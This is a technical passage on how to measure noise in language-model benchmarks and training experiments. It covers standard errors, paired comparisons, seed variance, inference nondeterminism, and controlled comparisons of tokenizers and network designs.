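A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. For questions marked right or wrong, a model that gets a share p of n questions right has

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On 1,000 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 1.45 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. Small benchmarks have much wider intervals. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a score of 85% has a standard error of 2.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error under every score.

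Suppose model A scores 70% on the 1,000 questions and model B scores 72%. Their standard errors are 1.45 and 1.42 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.45² + 1.42²), or about 2.0 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Counting the answers question by question gives more information:

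| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 50 |
| A wrong | 70 | 230 |

The models did equally well on 880 questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 120. Give each question +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (70 − 50)/1,000, or 2 points, and its standard error is

√((0.12 − 0.02²)/1,000) = 1.09 points

The gap is now 1.8 standard errors, and equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so B is probably better, but the result just misses the usual 5% threshold.

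Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The first calculation in effect treats A and B as unrelated, in which case they would disagree on about 412 questions, but they disagree on only 120. If the sample contains many easy questions, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. The correlation between A's and B's results is 0.71. Miller wants developers to publish this correlation so that readers can work out the paired standard error without the raw answers.

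The numbers in the example are close to real ones. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared two sizes of BERT on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The larger model correctly answered 7% of the questions that the smaller got wrong, and the smaller correctly answered 4.5% that the larger got wrong.

To find how many questions would settle the matter, Miller gives a formula that reduces in this case to

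n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1196 / 0.02²

where 0.1196 is the variance of the question-by-question differences and 0.02 is the gap to detect. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The answer is about 2,350 questions, against about 8,100 for an unpaired comparison. With 1,150 questions, a gap of exactly 2 points would just reach the threshold, but a real 2-point advantage would show up as a smaller gap about half the time. On the original 1,000 questions, the smallest advantage that the test could reliably detect is about 3 points.

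These formulas assume that questions are independent, which is wrong when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller measured the standard error of Anthropic's models on DROP and found that it was 1.34 points when the groups were taken into account and 0.44 when they were not. Accounting for groups multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics questions in several languages, but by only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

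Published intervals often omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. Separate intervals also don't allow a paired test. When Biderman and colleagues scored full answers on ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B led Falcon-7B by 3.3 points, and each score had a margin of error of 2.8. From these figures alone the gap is 1.6 standard errors, but the paired result could be well above or below that. Testers who saved the raw answers can run the paired test with *evalci* (2026), a library that reads lm-eval and HELM output. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired testing to more than two models.

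### Sampled answers

A model that writes out its answers normally chooses each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for nine models, each tested 20 times with different random seeds. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 problems.

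The remedy is to ask each question several times, average its scores, and calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating 1,000 questions asked ten times as 10,000 questions would give a standard error that is far too small. Repeating has diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

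Some testers instead set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will then always get it right, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, the result is no more precise than a single random attempt, and averaging over repeats can no longer improve it.

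### Different answers at zero temperature

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at zero temperature, where its answer should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, gave 80 different answers when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

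The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's output depends on very many such sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

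The order changes with batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, because the software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no user can control. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributed the changes to a graphics processor's many parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Horace He's Thinking Machines article showed that this is not the main cause, since a processor that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

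He's team rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. But in a test on a smaller Qwen model, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with a better version of one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, widely used software for running models. The fix does not guarantee the same answer on another type of processor or with another software version.

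Changing the hardware or batch size can shift scores substantially for models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at zero temperature on all 12 combinations of two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, it was 1.7 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, both models had standard deviations of about 1 point or less. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

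Base models scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers should have this problem much less, because it affects only near-ties. Identical output is useful for checking somebody else's result, but it does not make the score a better estimate of ability, because a model that was almost as likely to answer differently will now repeat the same answer every time.

### Training the same model again

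All the error bars so far are for fixed weights. They cover the variation from using other questions or making other attempts, but not from another training run. With 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, B's 2-point lead over A would be 18 standard errors. We would then have no doubt that B's weights are better than A's on such questions, but B's recipe might still lose if both teams trained again. Only more training runs can reduce that uncertainty.

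Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished a model "artifact" from the "procedure" that made it. Most research on BERT had used the single set of weights that Google published, so it was unclear which findings held for BERT's training procedure in general. Sellam and colleagues trained the smaller BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and data order. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips. They fine-tuned each model five times per task. On most GLUE tasks the original BERT's score lay within the range of the 25. However, it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did on SQuAD, a reading test. The original training text was no longer available, so differences in the training set-up may explain part of these gaps.

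Sellam and colleagues also published the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that estimates the combined uncertainty from seeds and test questions. A program randomly draws 25 models from the original 25, allowing repeats, draws a new set of test questions in the same way, and calculates the average score. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the averages measures the uncertainty.

Later studies repeated the experiment with models that read from left to right. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gap that two runs of the same recipe would exceed only one time in twenty.

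| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | 95% margin from the questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, full answers | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, letters | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 1.11 | 3.1 |
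| COPA (everyday causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 8.3 | 2.15 | 6.0 |

A 2-point gain on HellaSwag would therefore almost certainly appear again after retraining, while the same gain on ARC-Challenge might not. With a known standard deviation of 0.8, reliably detecting a 2-point advantage takes about three runs of each recipe, and detecting a 1-point advantage takes about ten. The figures for variation between seeds are probably a little low, because all ten models received the data in the same order.

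Data order adds about as much noise to the loss as starting weights do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each condition, and reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Fixing only one of them therefore removes little of the noise.

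*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all on the Pile. The runs differed in their starting weights and in the make-up of their batches. Accuracy and the order in which the models learned things were mostly consistent across seeds, and larger models reliably beat smaller ones. But in two of the ten largest models, the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final scores fell well below the rest. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these two. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict the final result reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

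Models with similar scores can also give different answers. Agreement between two seeds on individual questions was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Zhong and colleagues also found that BERT models from different pre-training seeds gave different answers to about 10% of the questions, although the standard deviation of their overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Anyone who studies which questions a recipe gets right needs several seeds, even if the total score is steady.

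In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that changing only the random seed moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research. Many published improvements in network design are no larger than this. The finding does not really conflict with results that show less variation. The gap between the best and worst of several runs is naturally two or three times their standard deviation, and runs steady enough to rank models of different sizes may be too noisy to detect a 2-point gain.

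### A published gain with different seeds

Pre-pretraining means training a model briefly on artificial strings, such as nested brackets, before training it on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that this saved a one-billion-parameter model 33% of its training tokens, but the result came from a single run.

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested the warm-up with three seeds per set-up, in six European languages, with two tokenizers, three model sizes and four kinds of bracket string. They measured how many tokens sooner a model reached the loss of one trained without the warm-up. Of the 48 set-ups with the smallest models, the warm-up helped with all three seeds in 20, hurt with all three in six, and helped or hurt depending on the seed in the other 22.

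If the warm-up had no effect and each run were equally likely to gain or lose, about six set-ups would gain in all three runs and about six would lose in all three. The 20 set-ups that gained in all three therefore suggest a real benefit, though several set-ups shared the same comparison run, so their results are not independent. The benefit was clearest in English, the language of the original claim, where seven of eight set-ups gained in all three runs. In nearly half the set-ups, however, the runs disagreed, so a team with only one run could have reported either a gain or a loss.

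### Fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning adds its own randomness through the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT twice, the two versions disagreed on 7% to 9% of the questions. The project described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had been comparing fine-tuning recipes on one run each. When its researchers changed only the seed, scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar over questions allowed for, and some of the effects they had been reporting were smaller than this variation.

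Comparing base models after fine-tuning requires fine-tuning each one with several seeds and averaging the scores. This is practical, but it doesn't measure how much the scores vary with the pre-training seed, because all the fine-tuned versions of a base model start from the same weights.

### When a second training run is too expensive

Few teams have the compute to repeat a large pre-training run, but they can repeat a smaller one to check whether a gain is luck. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on a method for cleaning web pages, reports five runs on its own corpus and five on a rival's, using models with 400 million parameters. The combined benchmark score averaged 0.154 on its own corpus and 0.142 on the rival's, with standard deviations below 0.004, and the worst run on its own corpus beat the best run on the rival's. This is strong evidence of a real difference at this size, but it does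 not show how noisy larger runs are. In *PolyPythias*, outliers appeared only at the largest size.

Another way is to run the comparison once at each of several model sizes, because one lucky seed can't explain gains in many separate runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested pre-pretraining, a warm-up on bracket strings, on models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with four mixtures of training text. They ran nearly every configuration once and repeated one setting with three seeds. The warm-up raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations of size and mixture, and it beat the same number of warm-up steps on ordinary text in ten.

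The pattern supports the general claim much better than any single case. On one mixture the warm-up lowered the score by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and made no difference at 3 billion. With one run of each, we can't tell whether that mixture really gains less or the runs were unlucky. An effect that depends on model size would look just as irregular.

Testing many checkpoints of one run takes almost no extra compute. *Signal and Noise* reports a range of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge among the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters, so comparing only final checkpoints can suggest a difference between two equally good runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the gap between runs over the second half of training. In *Signal and Noise*, which used 20 extra training runs, benchmarks that varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between seeds (R² of 0.82 for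 starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Late checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy without a second run.

Checkpoints from a single run cannot show whether that run was lucky, because they all share the same starting point and data order. Riazhskykh and colleagues saw loss curves so steady over the last 3,000 steps that they thought more training was unlikely to change which model was ahead, but changing the seed often did.

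A new recipe may win only at the learning rate its developer happened to choose, so it is useful to train each recipe at several rates. If the new recipe wins at every rate, the choice of rate and a single freak run are both unlikely explanations. But these runs are not repeats, so part of the spread between them comes from some rates being better than others. If the runs share a seed, a lucky start may also help all of them. Comparing only the best run of each recipe favours whichever recipe had more attempts.

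Rerunning with the same seed is an even weaker check. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on a method for updating weights, reports that repeating its own runs with the same nominal seed in four close comparisons changed the final loss by up to 0.0029 and left the ranking unchanged. This shows that the code gives nearly the same result twice, but not whether the ranking would hold with other starting weights or data orders.

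A team can also choose a less noisy measure. Madaan and colleagues recommend using the probability a model gives to the correct answer rather than accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the average score divided by its standard deviation across seeds was 382 for probability and 46 for accuracy. This gap overstates the advantage of probability, because guessing among four answers already gives the correct one a probability of 25%, and the ten models averaged only 26.8%. Counting only the part of each score above guessing, the ratios are about 26 and 17, and on HellaSwag accuracy has the higher ratio.

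Allen-Zhu trains small models on artificial tasks that each require one skill, such as following a chain of links through a list. Unlimited clean data makes the differences between network designs much clearer. Early results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text agree with those from the artificial tasks. However, a clear win on an artificial task does not show how large the gain on real text will be, or whether it will exceed the seed noise.

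## Retraining models with one thing changed

To find out what caused a gap between two models, researchers train new ones that differ in only one way, as in the rerun of BERT, ELMo and GPT-1. Each version in such an experiment is called an arm. The baseline arm uses the ordinary recipe, and each other arm makes one change to it.

Retraining is expensive. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, posted in November 2026, Allen-Zhu estimates that training one model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 hours on NVIDIA's H200 processor and costs roughly $100,000. Most researchers therefore use models of about a billion parameters and much shorter runs.

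### The procedure

1. Choose one change and define it exactly. "A different tokenizer" is too vague, because tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, in the text their makers built them from, and in how they handle digits, spaces and capitals.
2. Give every arm the same training text in the same order, the same network, the same code and, as far as possible, the same starting weights.
3. Tune every arm over the same range of settings, above all the learning rate. If the best rate lies at the edge of the range, widen the range.
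4. Repeat some runs with new seeds to measure the noise.
5. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, and plot each arm's loss and scores over the whole run.
6. Test the base models with one harness, before any fine-tuning that could add differences of its own.
7. Repeat the comparison with a larger model and a longer run.

Tuning the baseline matters as much as tuning the new version. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates and then trained every design at its two or three best. The tuned 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 2.5 points higher on ten benchmarks than NVIDIA's baseline, which was trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. The new design under study scored 0.8 points higher than the tuned baseline on a similar set of benchmarks. Its advantage over NVIDIA's baseline would have been roughly four times as large.

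Comparisons of optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights, show the same pattern. Developers of new optimizers claimed to cut training by 29% to 50%, but Wen and colleagues, whom Allen-Zhu cites, found a cut of at most 9% when the older optimizer was also well tuned.

In Allen-Zhu's runs too, MMLU scores moved by two to three points from one checkpoint to the next, about as much as the gains under study. Plotting the whole run avoids this problem and shows what share of training tokens a change saves, which is easy to compare across model sizes. If the baseline finishes at 60.6% after a trillion tokens and the new version reaches that score after 720 billion, the saving is 28%. A noisy curve can reach a score early by chance, so it is safer to smooth the curves first.

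### One name for two changes

Changing one named component may change two things at once. Switching from byte-pair encoding to UnigramLM, the main alternative for building a tokenizer's vocabulary, changes both the direction in which the vocabulary is built and the criterion for choosing tokens. Byte-pair encoding builds up its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of tokens, which removes the most tokens from the text at each step. UnigramLM starts with an oversized vocabulary and drops the tokens that matter least to the probability of the text under a simple model, which treats each token as independent of its neighbours.

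Models trained with byte-pair encoding often do better, but this does not by itself show that compressing text is the better goal, as many readers concluded, because the two methods also search in different directions. In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) built the two missing combinations of goal and search direction.

| Goal | Merging upwards | Pruning downwards |
|---|---|---|
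| Fewest tokens | Byte-pair encoding | TopDownComp (new) |
| Most probable text | BottomUpLL (new) | UnigramLM |

BottomUpLL merges pairs as byte-pair encoding does, but it also favours pairs that occur together more often than the frequencies of their parts would predict. Yavuz and colleagues trained language models with all four methods at several model and vocabulary sizes, in English and in several other languages. Merging upwards gave a lower BPB in nearly every setting, whether the goal was to compress the text or to make it probable, so the direction of the search explains most of the advantage of byte-pair encoding. With small vocabularies the goal mattered too, and making the text probable worked better. Neither the direction nor the goal consistently improved results on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

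### Equal tokens, equal text or equal compute

When the tokenizer changes, "keeping everything else fixed" can mean different things. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models with the Llama 3.2 1B architecture, each with a different existing tokenizer. Every run lasted 100,000 steps and covered about 105 billion tokens of web text, 40% of them English and the rest divided equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models shared starting weights where possible, so if two vocabularies both contained "dog", that token began with the same weights in both models.

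The same number of tokens covered different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. The table shows six of the 14 tokenizers. ByT5's reads raw bytes, and XGLM's comes from a multilingual model by Meta. The last column is calculated from the network's width, with 2,048 numbers per vocabulary entry for reading the token and another 2,048 for predicting it.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text seen in training (gigabytes) | Parameters tied to the vocabulary (millions) |
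|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 1 |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 131 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 206 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 525 |
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 411 | 621 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 1,049 |

The rest of the network has about a billion parameters in every case, so the XGLM version has about twice as many in total as the ByT5 version. It also scores 256,008 possible next tokens at every position, which by a rough count increases the arithmetic by half.

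Runs can be matched by tokens, text or compute, and each choice tests something different. Equal tokens suit a developer limited to a fixed number of training steps, since fitting more text into each step is a real advantage of a tokenizer. Equal text suits someone with a limited supply, for example in a small language, and shows how much each model learns from the same documents. Models with short tokens then train for more steps, and a ByT5 version would need about four and a half times as many as a Llama version. Equal compute would give more tokens to models with small vocabularies, because they need less arithmetic per token.

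Altıntaş and colleagues trained their models on the same number of tokens because they thought that models trained for different numbers of steps would be harder to compare. To check that this choice had not determined their results, they retrained four of the models on identical text. They tested all the models on their own benchmark of simple questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated and then altered with typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters and similar changes. They measured robustness as the share of its accuracy that a model loses on the altered questions, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% loses a quarter.

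| Tokenizer | Training tokens with equal text (billions) | Accuracy on unaltered questions, equal tokens | Same, equal text | Share of accuracy lost, equal tokens | Same, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 105 | 87% | 87% | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 | 100 | 86% | 81% | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3 | 115 | 88% | 81% | 26% | 25% |
| Comma | 170 | 84% | 86% | 22% | 24% |

The retrained models lost about as much accuracy as before, so the amount of text does not seem to determine robustness. The ranking of the four models changed, but by no more than chance could explain, since three Llama versions with different starting weights lost 24%, 26% and 27%.

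The results on unaltered questions are harder to interpret. Qwen3's version saw 10% more text in the second run but scored seven points lower. This may be partly because Altıntaş and colleagues kept questions that most of the original 14 models answered correctly, which favours those models over any newly trained one. The test also has only about 260 unaltered questions, most of them translations of the same 40. It therefore cannot show how much training on equal tokens rather than equal text affects accuracy.

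### The size of the tokenizer's effect on robustness

The 14 models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy when the questions were altered. The model trained with TokenMonster, whose small vocabulary comes from English text alone, lost the least, and every other model lost at least 22%. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to consistency, because TokenMonster limits how many ways the same word can be split into tokens. However, its model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%. Losing 17% of 76% leaves about 63%, and losing 24% of 84% leaves about 64%. By this rough calculation, TokenMonster's model answered no more of the altered questions correctly than the average model did.

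Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or training length does, partly because three Llama versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. But that four-point improvement is nearly as large as the whole range among the 13 tokenizers other than TokenMonster. The released Qwen3-8B, trained on far more text, lost only 11% on the same benchmark, while the *TokSuite* model with Qwen3's tokenizer lost 26%. These two models differ in data, size and training length, so the comparison can't show which factor helped most, but together the three mattered more than any change of tokenizer in the study.

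Altıntaş and colleagues also report that all their models reached a similar BPB, which they take as a sign that training went equally well. By their description, they divided the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, whereas BPB normally divides it by the number of bytes. Their figure therefore cannot be used to tell whether the models predicted text equally well.

### Forty-six tokenizers in one network

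Existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can show that the tokenizer matters but seldom why. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) built 44 tokenizers, varying the method of building the vocabulary, the text used to build it, and the rules for splitting text beforehand. Two existing tokenizers, from Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, served as references. Nearly all the tokenizers had a vocabulary of about 128,000, so the models trained with them had the same 1.27 billion parameters, and training on the same number of tokens took nearly the same compute. Each model trained on 9.2 billion tokens of English, 30 other languages, mathematics and program code.

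The table gives some of the results. The tokenizers in it that Meister built all use similar splitting rules, modelled on GPT-4o's, and differ mainly in the ways listed. "Balanced" text mixes English, other languages, mathematics and code.

| Tokenizer | BPB on held-out text | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, balanced text | 0.7131 | 82.0% |
| Byte-pair encoding, half English and half code | 0.7252 | 81.9% |
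| Byte-pair encoding, English only | 0.7382 | 81.7% |
| SuperBPE, balanced text | 0.7236 | 80.4% |
| UnigramLM, balanced text | 0.7338 | 83.4% |
| Llama 3 (existing) | 0.7198 | 82.6% |

When the same version was retrained with different seeds, BPB had a standard deviation of 0.0011. Building the vocabulary from English alone raised BPB by 0.025, or 3.5%, far more than the variation between seeds. Models using UnigramLM also predicted text clearly worse than those using byte-pair encoding but were among the best at grammar, so a developer would choose a different tokenizer depending on which measure they used.

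Close candidates were impossible to tell apart. The 20 best scores ranged from 0.7116 to 0.7185, and most neighbours in the ranking differed by less than one standard deviation. The top tokenizer was a copy of another with one setting changed. Meister had included the copy as a control because the change should not matter, but it beat the original by 0.0015.

The ranking also depends on the test text. One tokenizer built from English and five other widely used languages had one of the lowest BPBs on held-out text, most of which came from those languages. On translated sentences in all 31 training languages, it did worse than the balanced version (1.182 against 1.161).

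The largest effect came from whether a token could run across a line break, a detail that few developers mention. Meister trained a second set of models on 20 billion tokens of mathematics and code and tested them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Scores ran from 0% to 25%. Two of the models had tokenizers that differed only in whether they allowed such tokens. The model whose tokenizer allowed them scored 1.6%, and the other scored 21.6%. The standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 points, so one pair proves little, but the pattern held across the set. Models whose tokenizers joined punctuation to a following line break averaged 7.5%, and the rest averaged 22.6%. On HumanEval, another programming test, all the models scored between 13% and 18%.

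Meister also tried to predict results from measurements of the tokenizer alone, which take seconds. Tokenizers that used their vocabulary more evenly tended to have lower (better) BPB on the 31 languages, with a correlation of −0.80. But a formula fitted to 39 of the tokenizers predicted that Llama 3's would come first in BPB on held-out text, and it came 21st. Such measurements can rule out poor tokenizers before training, but they cannot pick the best of several good ones.

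### What text normalisation does to a trained model

Meister built some tokenizers in matched pairs, one that converts text to NFC, the standard Unicode form that Qwen's tokenizer uses, and one that doesn't. The bits-per-byte (BPB) figures come from the general models, and the MBPP scores come from the models trained on mathematics and code.

| Splitting rules | BPB without NFC | BPB with NFC | MBPP without NFC | MBPP with NFC |
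|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o style | 0.7131 | 0.7133 | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude style | 0.7156 | 0.7152 | 25.0% | 22.4% |
| Digits grouped from the right | 0.7138 | 0.7138 | 7.2% | 10.4% |

None of these differences exceeds the seed noise. On the sentences in 31 languages, NFC lowered BPB in all three pairs, but only by 0.002 or 0.003. A small effect is to be expected, since most web text is already in NFC.

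Normalisation that deletes characters can distort a comparison much more. Three of Meister's English-only tokenizers had no tokens for 32 of the 256 byte values, because those bytes never occurred in the text she built them from. The software silently dropped these bytes from its input. One of them was the carriage return, an old line-ending character that appeared in 3% of the test documents for code but not in the training code. A model with one of these tokenizers reached a BPB of 0.371 on code, the second-best of 25. After Meister added the missing bytes and retrained, the BPB rose to 0.399 and the model fell to 23rd place, because it now had to predict characters it had never seen in training. Comparing the decoded tokens with the original text would have revealed the fault.

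Stronger normalisation can make a model much more robust. NFKC, another Unicode normalisation form, also replaces decorative characters, such as a circled "P", with plain ones. One part of the *TokSuite* benchmark consists of questions rewritten in such characters.

| Unicode form | Tokenizers | Share of accuracy lost on decorative text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ten tokenizers, including those of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o | 53–61% |
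| NFD (separates accents from letters) | TokenMonster | 51% |
| NFC | Qwen3, Aya | 57%, 58% |
| NFKC | XGLM | 11% |

XGLM's tokenizer differs from the others in many ways, but NFKC is clearly the cause here, because it turns most of the altered questions back into the originals before they reach the model. The released XGLM model with 564 million parameters also lost 11%. However, the model cannot write the characters that its tokenizer removes. For example, NFKC turns a superscript "²" into an ordinary "2", so the model cannot distinguish "x²" from "x2". XGLM's tokenizer also reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, which makes it a poor choice for program code.

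### Network designs at 100 billion and a trillion tokens

Comparisons of network designs can also miss real differences. When Allen-Zhu compared several carefully tuned designs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds.

The new study repeated the comparison in 64 runs, using models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on one to two trillion tokens. Sixteen of these runs tested Canon layers in an ordinary Transformer. A Transformer normally passes information between tokens through attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. A Canon layer also links each token directly to the three before it. It multiplies the internal values of these four tokens by learned weights and adds the result to the token's own values. The layers increase the number of parameters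 by less than 0.2%.

| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks, ordinary | Average, with Canon layers | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, with Canon layers | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

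In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. A result this consistent is unlikely to be luck, although the runs in each setting shared a seed and a data order. The Canon version also used a reduced form of position encoding, the part of a network that keeps track of word order, so the gain is the combined effect of both changes.

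The gain became visible only in the new runs, which were at least ten times as long and used better training text, part of which a language model had rewritten. Allen-Zhu cannot say which of the two changes made the difference.

The other 48 runs compared linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that the network updates at every token. The usual versions of three such designs, GLA, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, divide their parameters differently and have memories of different sizes. Allen-Zhu gave all three the same division of parameters and the same memory size, which meant halving Mamba2's usual depth and adding a component it normally lacks. The results apply to these adjusted versions and may not hold for the usual Mamba2.

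On the 13 benchmarks, nearly all the linear models matched or beat the ordinary Transformer, but they were worse at finding information in their input. When Allen-Zhu gave the models a few birth years mixed with 500 unrelated tokens and asked for one of the years, every linear model scored below the Transformers of its size. Standard benchmarks can miss such a weakness, so a comparison of designs also needs tests of the abilities that the designs are likely to affect.

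### Layer normalisation

Models differ in where they apply layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. The original Transformer and BERT apply it after each block has added its output to the running values, while GPT-2 and most later models apply it to the input of each block. Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that the older placement produces very large weight updates early in training, so it needs a warm-up period with a low learning rate, but the newer placement can do without one. Training both versions without a warm-up would therefore make the older placement look worse than it would if both had one.

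Developers have since tried other positions for the normalisation. For Olmo 2, Ai2 moved it to the output of each block, just before the addition, and added more normalisation inside attention. Ai2 reported that these changes made training steadier, which matters because sudden jumps in the loss can ruin a long run.

The type of normalisation seems to matter less. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which rescales values without shifting their average to zero, and this saves some arithmetic. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues replaced it with an S-shaped function that squeezes extreme values. They trained Llama-style models of four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens each. The loss and average benchmark score were almost identical to those of the same models with RMSNorm. However, 200 billion tokens is a short run for a 70-billion-parameter model, and Allen-Zhu's experience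 suggests that a small difference could appear with longer training.

### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3

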